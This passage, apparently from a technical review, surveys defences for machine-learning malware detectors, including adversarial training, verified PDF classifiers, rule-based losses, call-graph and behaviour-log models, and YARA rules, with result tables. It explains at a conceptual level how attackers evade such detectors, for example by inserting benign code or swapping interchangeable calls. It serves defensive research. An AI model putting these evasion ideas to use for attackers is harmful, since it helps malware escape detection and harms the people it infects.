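A detector that used only the conserved features also resisted the realistic attack completely, but it missed 11% of malware at a false positive rate of 4%. A new attack that hid these features from a flawed parser evaded it every time. The detector trained with the conserved features fixed still caught 98% of the files in that attack, because it had learned to use other features too.

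Training on the realistic attack gave less general protection. When Tong and colleagues switched to an attack that only adds features, detectors hardened this way caught almost nothing, while detectors trained with conserved features fixed caught everything. This seems to contradict the Windows results, but the two studies simulated different attackers. Dyrmishi and colleagues used small changes and retrained once, while Tong and colleagues allowed large changes and retrained repeatedly, which exposed their detectors to a much wider range of variants than any one attack tool would produce.

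### Properties that a defender can verify

A detector that survives six attacks may still fail against a seventh. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* describes how to train a neural network so that a computer can prove, for a given file, that no change of a certain kind will let it evade detection.

The method uses the tree structure of a PDF and defines the distance between two documents as the number of branches directly under the root that differ. The researchers' data has 42 possible branches of this kind, including those for pages and metadata. Inserting one page or a thousand changes only the pages branch, so the distance is 1 in both cases. A limit on the number of changed features would treat the two insertions very differently, because the pages branch alone covers 1,195 yes-or-no features, compared with four for metadata.

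An insertion property at distance 1 requires that a malicious PDF stay classified as malicious whatever the attacker inserts into any one branch. A deletion property requires the same for deletions. Larger distances allow changes to more branches at once. Some of these changes would break the malware, but including them is safe as long as doing so doesn't cause too many false alarms.

The pages branch allows up to 2^1195 combinations of insertions, too many to check one by one. The method instead gives each feature the attacker can change a range from 0 to 1 and calculates the range of possible outputs. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − b − c. If the file has a = 1 and the attacker can insert b and c, the output must lie between 0 and 2. The method repeats this calculation at each layer until it reaches the final scores. If the lowest possible malicious score is above the highest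 possible benign score, no permitted insertion can evade the detector.

Simple ranges quickly become too wide because they ignore dependencies between quantities. If two units both output b, their difference is always 0, but ranges alone would put it anywhere from −1 to 1. The researchers therefore used symbolic interval analysis, which tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs for as long as possible. A verified file is guaranteed to be safe from the changes in question, but a file that fails verification may also be safe.

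Training minimises the ordinary loss plus an upper bound on the worst loss within the permitted changes. Limiting the distance of these changes helps prevent false alarms, because a malicious PDF changed without limit can look just like a benign one. Earlier adversarial training raised false positive rates to 85% for a PDF detector and 67% for an Android one.

The next table gives the share of 3,461 malicious test files that each detector provably classifies correctly. (The paper also gives the number of files as 3,416.)

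| Detector | False positive rate | Deletion, one branch | Deletion, two branches | Insertion, one branch | Insertion, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained on one-branch deletion and insertion | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Trained on both and on insertion in all branches | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

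The monotonic trees resist insertion at least as well as the other detectors, as expected from the proof for monotonic classifiers, but they have almost no protection against deletion. The networks trained on combined properties resist both.

This difference mattered when the researchers removed all limits on the attacker and tailored attacks to each defence, using real files checked in a sandbox. Every file evaded the monotonic detector after changes to at most ten features. Evading the network trained on the two one-branch properties required changing at least 263 features. The feature counts exaggerate the extra effort, because inserting one object can change many features, and the number of edits rose only 3.7-fold. The network trained on all three properties still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of attacks.

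The networks' advantage over the monotonic detector was smaller in other tests. When the attacker could alter feature vectors freely, 15 changes were enough to evade the monotonic detector on every file and the two-property network on about 89%. The researchers used an exact method to attack the monotonic detector's trees and an approximate one to attack the network, which may have missed some evasions. When they placed malicious content inside benign documents, the monotonic detector caught 48.8% and the three-property network 50.8%, a difference of five files out of 250.

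This protection increases false alarms. Out of 2,698 benign test files, the ordinary network wrongly flagged about 2, the two-property network 15 and the three-property network 51. Even the two-property network's rate, about 0.6%, is several times the 0.1% maximum that many uses require.

### A commercial detector that reads behaviour reports

Adversarial training also works for dynamic analysis, at least when the defender knows the attacker's options. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a model from a widely used commercial antivirus product. The model analyzes sandbox reports that list the files, registry keys, commands, Windows functions, mutexes and services a program used.

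They first worked out what an attacker could change in such a report without access to the malware's source code. Additions are possible in every category, and replacements in every category except Windows functions, where a substitute might break the program. They ruled out removals. A replacement also has to be consistent, so if a program gives a file a new name, that name must appear wherever the report mentions the file.

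Incer and colleagues discarded mutex names because attackers can change them. In this approach, the detector keeps such features but learns in training not to rely on particular names.

The simulated attacker used reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error which permitted changes lowered the detector's score. After each of 15 rounds, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues retrained the detector on original and altered reports. They then trained a new attacker from scratch against the final version, because a detector may resist the attacker it was trained against and still have other weaknesses. The attacker could make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes to reports that averaged about 1,000 entries.

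| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Feasible changes only | 0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Gradient-based training was nearly useless, as it had been for Windows files in the experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Training on feasible changes also altered what the model relied on. In a version that distinguished malware families, Windows functions became the most important evidence, which makes sense because they were the only entries the attacker could not replace.

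The near-zero figures probably overstate how well the method works. All the malware came from three families that show their behaviour without an internet connection, and the ordinary model already classified 99% of programs correctly. The new attacker could make the same kinds of changes as the one used in training. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that a detector resists evasion with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker using these changes succeeds with probability 1 − p. But nobody knows whether a trained attacker is the best possible one, so the measured 0% doesn't guarantee that a better attacker would also fail.

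The researchers also edited the reports instead of the programs. Running every altered program in a sandbox would have taken about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. Editing reports is reasonable for a defender as long as the edits match what real programs can do, but the researchers checked this by hand in only a few cases.

### When attackers gain new options

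In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the defender's list of changes is incomplete. They hardened seven Android detectors against an attacker who knows the detector completely and inserts pieces of benign apps into malware.

Detectors were harder to evade when the simulated attacker used in training combined the same available pieces in more varied ways. One simulated attacker used the method of Pierazzi and colleagues, which always takes the most promising piece and so keeps choosing from a small group. Detectors trained against it still missed 35.6% of attacks that used this method and 62.4% of attacks by a reinforcement-learning attacker. Training against the reinforcement-learning attacker, which tried more varied combinations, reduced these figures to 16.3% and 9.9%.

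The stronger training lowered the average F1 score in the first test month from 80.4 to 74.8. A random forest lost only 1.5 points and let through less than 4% of either kind of attack, while SecSVM, a linear model designed to resist evasion, lost almost 18. Over three years, however, average F1 was slightly higher with adversarial training than without it (29.5 against 26.7), perhaps because the altered apps helped the detectors handle some of the ways malware changes.

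McFadden and colleagues then trained the detectors on only half the pieces of benign code that attackers could insert. Attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but this rose to 91.3% when they could use all the pieces, even though the other half added no new kinds of change.

Defenders should expect adversarial training to protect only against changes similar to those used in training. This is a serious weakness in a defence against added code, because a monotonic detector withstands inserted code that it has never seen. Adversarial training is easier to justify where attackers can replace or delete content, as in behaviour reports and PDFs, though the same limit applies there.

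Routine updates can also undo the hardening. Each month for three years, McFadden and colleagues retrained the Android detectors on 400 newly labelled apps. With ordinary updates, the success rate of an attacker trained at the start rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When the updates also included attacked versions of the new malware, the rate was 0.6%. Average F1 was then 49.0, compared with 49.8 for detectors that had monthly updates but no adversarial training. However, the attacker learned nothing new during the three years, whereas a real one presumably would.

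## Writing expert rules into the training loss as logical constraints

Adversarial training needs attacked files, and ones that still work are slow to make. Experts already know many edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as altering the unused part of the DOS header. At the end of their survey of attacks on Windows detectors, Demetrio and colleagues proposed writing this knowledge into the training loss as constraints, hoping that a detector would learn to withstand such edits without seeing examples of them. They doubted that adversarial training would be enough, because a file has so many bytes and attackers can change them in so many ways. They also hoped the constraints would give networks that read raw bytes some of the benefits of hand-designed features.

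The proposal is one paragraph on future work, with no formula or experiment. For a method, it cites *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the survey. That paper was later published as *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci and colleagues, 2022).

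In their proposal, Demetrio and colleagues wanted a detector to treat two versions of the same program alike. The cited method, by Melacci and colleagues, instead uses rules about how the labels of a single input relate to each other, such as that every cat is an animal.

### From a rule to a penalty

The classifier has one output for each label, between 0 and 1. Write c for the "cat" output and a for the "animal" output. The rule that cats are animals fails only if something is a cat and not an animal. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "not a" with 1 − a turns this into a number:

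penalty = c(1 − a).

If the outputs are 0.9 for cat and 0.2 for animal, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the animal output rises to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.045. The penalty is also only 0.04 when the cat output is 0.05 and the animal output is 0.2, because the rule applies only to cats. Similarly, the rule "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird" gives the penalty f × e × (1 − b), where f, e and b are the outputs for flies, lays eggs and bird.

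Training then minimises

loss on labelled examples + λ × average over all examples of [ μ₁p₁(x) + … + μₖpₖ(x) ],

where pₕ(x) is the penalty for rule h on input x, μₕ is that rule's weight, and λ sets the importance of the rules as a whole. The penalties depend only on the classifier's outputs, so they also work on unlabelled examples. If every example were fully labelled, the labels would already contain the information in the rules.

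Training can reduce the 0.72 penalty above by raising the animal output or lowering the cat output. A penalty does not identify which output is wrong, so only the labelled examples can determine which change is correct.

### Rejecting contradictory labels

Melacci and colleagues also use the same penalties after training. If their weighted sum for a new input exceeds a threshold τ, the classifier rejects the input instead of labelling it. An attacker who alters a picture of a motorbike until the classifier labels it a cat may neglect the related labels, so the classifier may still label the picture a vehicle and not an animal.

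Detection relies on the classifier's outputs violating the rules on unusual inputs. If the outputs satisfied the rules everywhere, an attacked image would get wrong but consistent labels, and the rules could not reveal the attack. Training therefore only encourages the outputs to follow the rules, and only on the training data.

In an invented example, a malware detector might have one output for "malicious" (m) and another for "ransomware" (r). The rule that all ransomware is malicious gives the penalty r(1 − m). The detector flags files with m of at least 0.5 and rejects files with a penalty above 0.3.

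| Version of the file | r | m | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045 | Flagged |
| Attacker lowers m only | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.595 | Rejected |
| Attacker lowers both | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | Accepted as benign |

In the last row, the attacker gets past the rule by making its condition false. Melacci and colleagues guard against this by requiring at least one main label to apply, and they give this requirement ten times the weight of the other rules. This makes sense for their photographs, since each one shows something. It would do little for malware, because a benign program has no malware labels, so the outputs the attacker wants are already consistent with the rules.

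### Tests on photographs

All the evidence from Melacci and colleagues comes from three image collections, one of animals, one of everyday objects, and one of objects with their parts labelled. Only 30% of the training images had labels, and many of those labels were incomplete.

The table gives accuracy on the seven main animal classes for their better-trained network. One attacker did not know the rules and practised on a substitute model, while the other knew both the model and the rules. Rejecting an attacked image counts as correct, and rejecting any other image counts as an error.

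| Classifier | No attack | Attacker without the rules | Attacker with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.6% | 51.2% | 25.6% |
| Rules in the loss | 99.1% | 76.7% | 31.7% |
| Rules for rejection | 92.7% | 88.9% | 39.3% |
| Rules for both | 93.2% | 98.3% | 60.7% |
| Rejection without rules | 98.6% | 91.0% | 37.3% |

Putting the rules in the loss did not reduce accuracy and helped a good deal against the first attacker. Using them for rejection helped more, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about six points, because Melacci and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 10% of the images used for tuning. A malware detector could not treat one ordinary file in ten as an attack, though it could perhaps send such files to a sandbox, at some expense.

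The last row shows results for an existing defence that rejects images unlike the training data and needs no expert. It did about as well as rule-based rejection on an ordinary network, with no loss of accuracy. Rule-based rejection did clearly better only when the network had also been trained with the rules.

On the everyday objects, the two uses of rules together raised accuracy against the informed attacker only from 29.0% to 37.6%. The rules for these objects mostly state which group each one belongs to, and a fooled classifier often chose a wrong object along with its matching group. More detailed rules seem to give an attacker more chances to break one. In the animal data, removing the rules about mammals and birds weakened the defence against the uninformed attacker. Introducing four wrong rules, either new or altered, also lowered accuracy, but rejection still helped, so the experts'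 rules do not have to be perfect.

### When the attacker satisfies the rules

A contradiction between labels exposes an attack only if the attacker fails to remove it. The informed attacker in these tests added the rule penalty to the quantity the attack minimises. In one example, the attack made the classifier label an albatross as an ostrich. The penalty first rose, then fell below the rejection threshold while the label stayed wrong.

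Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that this attack always succeeds if it can change the input enough. Their co-author Sotgiu explains in his doctoral thesis that the same is true of any defence, because an attacker with no limits could replace the input with one from another class. Malware attackers are limited by the need to keep the program working, which none of these label rules takes into account.

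Melacci and colleagues answer that attackers often won't know the rules. This is doubtful in security, where a rule such as "ransomware is malicious" is easy to guess. Attackers may also succeed without knowing the rules. On a less thoroughly trained network that used the rules for both purposes, a standard attack that ignored them and was prepared on a substitute model reduced accuracy to 56.0%. Melacci and colleagues found that this attack can push images so far into the wrong class that the related labels change to match.

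Other work on images suggests that requiring consistent labels makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, found that an ordinary attack on a gender classifier for face photographs also reduced the accuracy of a glasses classifier from 98.7% to 88.4%. Rejecting inputs with inconsistent labels depends on side effects like this. They then designed an attack that changes the chosen labels while largely preserving the others. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, report that simply trying to hold the other labels fixed weakens an attack by pulling it in opposing directions, and they developed a method to address this.

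A rule would be harder to get around if its condition were a fact about the program that the attacker could not change, instead of another output of the same network. Suppose the invented detector used the rule "if the program rewrites most of the user's files, it is malicious", and a sandbox established whether it does. For ransomware, the condition would equal 1 and the penalty would be 1 − m, which only a higher malware score can reduce. But backup and disk-encryption programs also rewrite many files, so the rule would cause false alarms, much as a monotonic classifier does. (YARA rules can also check facts about a file, but they act outside the loss.)

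### A test on PDF malware

No well-known work trains a malware detector with a loss of this kind. In the closest test, *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies logical rules to the outputs of several classifiers instead of adding them to a classifier's loss. The researchers used 16,800 clean and 11,960 malicious PDFs, described by 3,514 yes-or-no features of their structure. They picked 14 of these features by hand, six common in malicious files and eight common in benign ones, and trained a classifier to predict each of the 14 from the whole file. If an attacker hides the action that runs when a document opens, the remaining features may still suggest that the file should contain one.

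Forty rules connect these predictions. Twenty-eight link the chosen features to the verdict, such as "a malicious file has an opening action" and "a benign file does not". The other 12 come from the structure of PDFs, such as "a script inside an opening action implies an opening action". Each rule has a learned weight w, and the probability of a set of answers is proportional to

exp(sum of w over the rules that the answers satisfy).

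The sum includes the classifiers' confidence in the same way. An attacker therefore has to fool several classifiers at once and make their answers consistent with each other.

Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of files that the system classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after a given number of features change.

| Features changed | Best earlier ensemble | Multi-task baseline | With rules |
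|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| 7 | 22.6% | 53.8% | 54.5% |
| 8 | 8.9% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The paper's introduction presents the gain for PDFs as a rise from 22.6% to 54.5% at seven changes. The multi-task baseline, which apparently learns the extra predictions without the rules, already reaches 53.8%. At every distance tested, the rules add at most about five points to the best result without them.

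Even seven feature changes are few for a PDF, since inserting one object can alter many features. Most of the rules also describe only tendencies. For example, a malicious file with no opening action breaks one of them even if no one has altered the file to evade detection. The 12 structural rules, by contrast, follow from how a PDF is built.

### Learning the rules from data

Writing rules by hand takes time, and an expert may miss some. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned rules about features from ordinary data with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant, which starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any that a real example breaks.

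Suppose the data show four kinds of network connection: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. The algorithm deletes the rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS", because NTP over UDP violates it. It keeps "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS or NTP", which all four examples satisfy. This rule excludes SSH over UDP, which does not appear in the data.

A combination missing from the data may still be possible. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that with the most specific rules, the algorithm merely memorises its examples and excludes everything else. In their experiments they allowed only the most permissive form of rule, which leaves an attacker as much room as possible. They call this the worst-case adversary. (On the four connections above, that form is so permissive that no rule would survive.)

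Sheatsley and colleagues tested the idea on network intrusion records with 11 features, from which they learned 5,330 rules, and on phishing websites with 10 features, from which they learned 1,995. An attacker with full knowledge of the model used a standard gradient attack, and up to 82% of the resulting examples broke the rules. The researchers then tried to repair the rule-breaking examples by altering up to a fifth of their features, and counted any that still broke a rule as caught. This restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

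That figure is for an attacker who chose the changes first and considered the rules afterwards. Sheatsley and colleagues also designed an attack that changes one influential feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, and they could repair nearly all of them. Almost 60% of the standard attack's examples broke a rule. Their "worst case" therefore refers to the loosest rules, and the largest gain in accuracy came against the attack less suited to satisfying the rules.

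They suggest that operators could also look more closely at connections that break a rule. But 1.7% of the unmodified network test records and 0.45% of the phishing ones broke rules learned from the training data. Both rates are well above the 0.1% false-alarm limit common in malware detection.

Sheatsley and colleagues estimated that learning rules for DREBIN would take a little over two hours, but they did not test their method on malware. The estimate assumes about 560,000 possible rules, but in their scheme the number of possible rules doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Twenty features already give more than 560,000 rules, and DREBIN has about 545,000 features.

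Even with faster computers, a true rule about features would not stop an attacker who edits a working program, because every real file satisfies the rule. Such rules exclude only feature-space attacks that match no real program. They can make simulated attacks more realistic, although the format rules that Dyrmishi and colleagues tried did not improve training. If a real evasive file breaks a learned rule, that rule only describes what programs usually look like, and the attacker can respond by making the file look more typical, for example by inserting pieces of benign programs.

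## Representing program behaviour

If a detector's input describes what a program does instead of how its file is laid out, an attacker should have fewer ways to change the malware without breaking it. Ransomware can use any section names, for example, but it still has to rewrite its victim's files.

An attacker can edit a file directly, but a log of a program's behaviour is recorded while the program runs. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, point out that an attacker can change this log only by replacing operations with others that do the same job or by inserting irrelevant ones. Experts know a good deal about which operations are interchangeable, and monotonic classifiers already offer a defence against insertion.

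### Grouping interchangeable calls

The Android spyware XLoader went through six variants between April 2018 and late 2019. One version sent stolen phone identifiers to its server through a web request. Later versions used a plain network connection, then an encrypted one. Each method calls different Android functions, so a detector with one feature per function receives a different input for each method.

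*Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers with API Semantics to Detect Evolved Android Malware* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents APIGraph, a tool that gives such functions a shared feature. APIGraph takes its domain knowledge from Android's official documentation, which it turns into a graph. For Android 10, the graph contains 59,125 functions and 121,345 relations, such as "requires this permission" or "can fail with this error". Some relations appear only in ordinary sentences, so two security experts spent about three days writing 217 text templates to find them. XLoader's three methods all need permission to use the internet and can all fail with the same error, so they are close together in the graph.

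APIGraph then gives every item and every type of relation a vector. If relation r links function h to item t, training minimises

‖h + r − t‖².

Two functions with the same relation to the same permission are both pulled towards t − r, and therefore towards each other. A clustering algorithm divides the functions into 2,000 groups of about 30 on average, and the detector's features refer to groups instead of single functions.

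If an attacker replaces a function with another from the same group and changes nothing else, a detector that records only which groups are present gets the same input, so its verdict can't change, whatever model it uses. This doesn't protect against replacements from other groups, and the detector can no longer distinguish a harmless function from a harmful one in the same group.

Zhang and colleagues tested APIGraph only against ageing, the loss of accuracy as malware changes over time. They used 322,594 apps from 2012 to 2018, a tenth of them malicious, and trained four detectors on each year's apps and tested them on the next year's. The table shows approximate average F1 scores over the test year.

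| Detector | Single functions | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| MamaDroid | 0.627 | 0.748 |
| DroidEvolver | 0.734 | 0.877 |
| DREBIN | 0.750 | 0.867 |
| Neural network on DREBIN's features | 0.799 | 0.868 |

With grouping, analysts also had to label 33% to 96% fewer new apps to keep the detectors accurate. A later version, described in *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022), also covers Windows and slowed ageing by 5.9% to 19.6% across five detectors.

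These gains are at best indirect evidence of robustness. Malware authors change their code partly to avoid detection, so a detector that stays accurate for longer withstands some real attempts at evasion. But nobody in these tests targeted the detector, and Zhang and colleagues call obfuscation an "orthogonal problem". An attacker who knew the groups could try to replace a call with one from a different group, or add calls from groups that are common in benign apps.

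### From a program to a graph of calls

A list of calls doesn't record which parts of a program make them or how those parts work together. A function call graph does. It has a node for each function in the program and a link wherever one function calls another. Mal2GCN, the detector by Kargarnovin and colleagues that came up earlier as a monotonic classifier, gets from a Windows program to a score in five steps:

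1. A disassembler, which recovers instructions from a program file, finds the program's functions, along with the library calls and text strings in each.
2. Each function gets 1,000 counts, one for each of the 500 library calls and 500 strings that best separate malware from benign programs in the training data.
3. The detector links functions according to which calls which. It attaches any function that nothing seems to call to the program's main function.
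4. Each function's numbers combine with those of its neighbours. This happens twice, so the result reflects code up to two calls away.
5. The detector averages the results over all functions, and a small neural network turns the average into a score.

Suppose one function records keystrokes and calls another that sends data over the network. Many benign programs do one or the other, but doing both is more suspicious. After step 4, the numbers for the first function reflect both activities. Extracting the graph took about 0.3 seconds per program.

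Bytes appended to the file do not change this graph, so they can't change the score. Code added to the program's source does change the graph, and Kargarnovin and colleagues tested this using the 2,000 variants of one malicious program described earlier.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, reading raw bytes | 7.15% detected | 35.65% | 0.08% |
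| Mal2GCN | 40.05% detected | 75.20% | 100% |

The first column and the amount of added code both suggest that the graph helps even without special training. All the variants evaded ordinary MalConv once the attacker had added half as many lines as the original program had, but the attacker had to add more than five times the original number before all of them evaded ordinary Mal2GCN. Still, 40% is a poor detection rate, and complete protection came from combining the graph with non-negative weights. On unmodified files, those weights lowered the detection rate from 97.2% to 95.1%.

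Step 4 leaves a wider gap in the guarantee than the averaging in step 5 does. The published formula for step 4 divides each contribution by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of neighbours of the two functions involved, counting each function as its own neighbour. For example, a function that makes four suspicious calls and has one other neighbour, which makes none, has a combined value of 4/√(2 × 2) = 2. If it gains two more harmless neighbours, the value falls to 4/√(4 × 4) = 1, although the function still makes all four suspicious calls. The proof by Kargarnovin and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the links stay fixed while the counts rise. They tried a sum and a maximum in place of the average in step 5, which would have prevented dilution in that step, but the average performed best in their tuning.

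*IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025) reports that adding functions and links to an app's call graph can fool an ordinary graph neural network, and that retraining on the altered graphs restores high accuracy.

A graph of this kind also describes only the code that the disassembler can find in the file. Some of that code may never run, and packing can hide most of the real code. A log of the running program avoids both problems.

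### Logs that can only look worse

A program's log lists events, such as opening a file, with details such as the file's name. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) wanted to score logs while programs were still running on customers' machines, so that antivirus software could stop malware early. An ordinary classifier's score can rise and fall several times as new events are logged. The classifier may also learn to count some events, such as starting a process from a standard folder, in a program's favour.

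They therefore made every step from log to score monotonic:

1. The log becomes a graph that links each type of event to the details it occurred with. A new line can add links but never removes one.
2. The model extracts patterns, each of which is a set of event types with all the details they share. For example, if a program reads, writes and renames report.doc, those three event types and that file name form a pattern. New lines can extend a pattern or create another, but cannot delete one.
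3. Non-negative weights turn each pattern into 300 numbers, and the model keeps the highest value of each number across all patterns. An earlier version also used minimums and averages, which new patterns could lower.
4. A monotonic network computes the score from these numbers and from counts of 382 common groups of events.

Once a program's score crosses the threshold, harmless activity cannot bring it back down. In one ransomware log, the score crossed after about 350 events, so stopping the program at that point would have saved the remaining files.

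Chistyakov and colleagues trained the models on 2.9 million logs from their own sandbox and tested them on another 1.2 million. For the real-time test, they took the highest score each log reached at any point.

| Model | AUC, complete logs | AUC, real time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.999998 | 0.511 |
| Monotonic, linear | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Monotonic, deep network | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Monotonic, minimums and maximums of weighted sums | 0.994 | 0.994 |

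On complete logs, the best monotonic model scores a malicious log below a benign one in about 6,200 of every million pairs, compared with about 2 for the ordinary network. The paper does not report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, so it is impossible to say how much more malware a customer would miss.

On the 1,000 logs used to measure real-time detection, the ordinary network did hardly better than guessing. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because it had trained only on complete logs and a single high score at any moment was enough to classify a benign program as malware. Chistyakov and colleagues argue that training on partial logs wouldn't help, since malware may behave harmlessly for a long time and nobody can say how to label the early part of its log. They did not try simpler remedies, such as waiting for several high scores in a row.

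They also did not run any attacks. The guarantee covers only inserted events, so malware can still lower its score by replacing a suspicious operation or holding it back.

### Inserted activity

Zhan and colleagues measured how much inserted activity weakens ordinary log-based detectors. They took logs of Android apps from 2019 and used a neural network to generate harmless-looking sequences of calls, which they inserted into the malicious logs.

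| Detector or defence | F1, 5% inserted | F1, 40% inserted | Detection rate, 40% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a network that reads events in order) | 0.961 | 0.753 | 60.7% |
| Transformer | 0.968 | 0.822 | 70.2% |
| Grouping similar calls | 0.964 | 0.826 | 71.9% |
| Adversarial training | 0.964 | 0.850 | 77.1% |
| Behaviour units | 0.971 | 0.923 | 90.2% |

Grouping did little here, as one would expect of a defence against replacement. (The groups came from how calls occur together in logs, whereas APIGraph uses documentation.)

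The last row shows Zhan and colleagues' own method. It assumes that programs work in small units, such as opening, reading and closing a file. An algorithm picks the short sequences that best separate malicious from benign logs. The detector then looks for the events in each sequence in order, allowing others in between, and discards everything that isn't part of a known unit. This removes most inserted activity. The same filtering also raised the LSTM's F1 at 40% insertion from 0.753 to 0.870.

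But the inserted calls were not designed to get past this filter. An attacker who knew the units could insert complete units typical of benign apps, and the detector would keep them. Zhan and colleagues also changed only the logs, so it is unconfirmed whether working malware could produce every altered log. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also mostly changed only logs when they hardened a commercial model.

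Evasion carries over to working programs in at least some cases. *Tarallo* (2025) describes altered Windows malware that still evaded behavioural detectors when the researchers ran it again in a sandbox. Comparable measurements are scarce. *EXE-Bench* (2026), which ranks Windows detectors on accuracy, robustness and use of computing resources, leaves detectors trained on execution reports for future work.

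### From the sandbox to real machines

Malware may behave differently in a sandbox than on a victim's machine, as Raff and colleagues warned. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured the effect using about a million logs that an antivirus vendor recorded on customers' Windows machines in 2018. All detection rates are at a false positive rate of 1%.

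| Training logs | Test logs | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | about 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | about 49% |

Nobody had designed this malware to evade these models. Part of the drop in detection comes from the choice of files, since the vendor's behavioural component recorded only programs that its earlier checks could not classify. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match the mix on real machines, detection in that test fell from 93% to 63%.

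Differences between environments account for much of the rest. Logs from the same sandbox resemble each other closely, while logs from real machines vary widely, even for the same program. A model trained on sandbox logs can also learn the sandbox's quirks. For example, one file name appeared in the logs of 9% of the programs run in a sandbox, all of them malicious. On real machines, it appeared in the logs of 0.2% of programs, none malicious.

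Kaya and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes, often by stopping early, which leaves a very short log. The sandbox-trained models learned to treat short logs as suspicious. This improved their results in the sandbox but not on real machines, where short logs are no more likely to come from malware. A monotonic model of the kind Chistyakov and colleagues built could not learn this rule, because removing lines from a log can never raise the log's score.

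Kaya and colleagues then trained the models to give similar results for different logs of the same program, and adjusted the training data and labels to suit the harder files. Detection on real machines rose from 17% to 22% for sandbox-trained models and from 49% to 52% for the others. The test set had only about 400 malicious programs, all from one vendor's customers, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. A vendor with more data might do better, but training on the full set instead of half of it added only about five points.

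Ponte and colleagues note that dynamic analysis often does worse than static analysis when each is used alone. They point out that a single run produces many low-level events, most of them noise, and that benign and malicious programs often do similar things for different reasons. A sandbox can also run a program only for a limited time, and one run may miss the harmful part of the program.

Behavioural detection can still be useful despite these weaknesses. The malicious programs in Kaya and colleagues' data had already got past the vendor's defences and infected real machines, so catching half of them would be valuable. But their models analyse each log only once it is complete, and by then ransomware may have encrypted every file. An earlier decision would rest on less evidence, so Kaya and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on the performance of early detection.

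## Combining a learned detector with analyst-written rules

Analysts have put much of what they know into YARA rules, and antivirus products use these rules alongside learned models. Developers can combine the two by using rules to supply input features, to remove files from the training data, or to check every file before it reaches the model.

### What a YARA rule contains

According to YARA's documentation, a rule has a name and up to three sections. The metadata section holds details such as the author's name and has no effect on the verdict. The strings section lists patterns to look for, such as pieces of text or byte sequences with wildcards for the bytes that vary. The condition section defines which combination of patterns or other facts about the file triggers the rule.

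*Living off the Analyst* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reprints a rule for the Anubi ransomware that lists 20 strings. The rule flags a Windows program that contains at least two of five strings about antivirus products, three of four output messages, three of four names of security settings, and six of seven fragments of a command that deletes backups. Many of these strings could occur in harmless software, but the combination is very unlikely to.

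The condition also determines whether an attacker can switch a rule off by adding content. The Anubi rule only requires things to be present, so it behaves like a monotonic classifier, and a file that matches it will still match after any addition. YARA also allows conditions without this property:

| Condition | Can added content switch the rule off? |
|---|---|
| At least two of three strings are present | No |
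| A string occurs exactly six times | Yes, if it adds a seventh |
| A string is at a fixed position | Yes, if it moves the string |
| None of a set of strings is present | Yes, if it includes one of them |
| The file is smaller than 2 MB | Yes, if it makes the file too large |

Analysts have good reasons to use such conditions. A size limit, for example, can prevent false alarms, and a single "global" rule can apply that limit to a whole collection of rules.

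The format is still in use. In *YARA-X is stable!*, Alvarez (2025) announced the first stable version of a successor to the original program that has similar syntax. According to *yara-x 1.19.0*, from the scanning service VirusTotal, the service runs tens of thousands of rules on billions of files. The experiments below used at most a few thousand.

### Rules as input features

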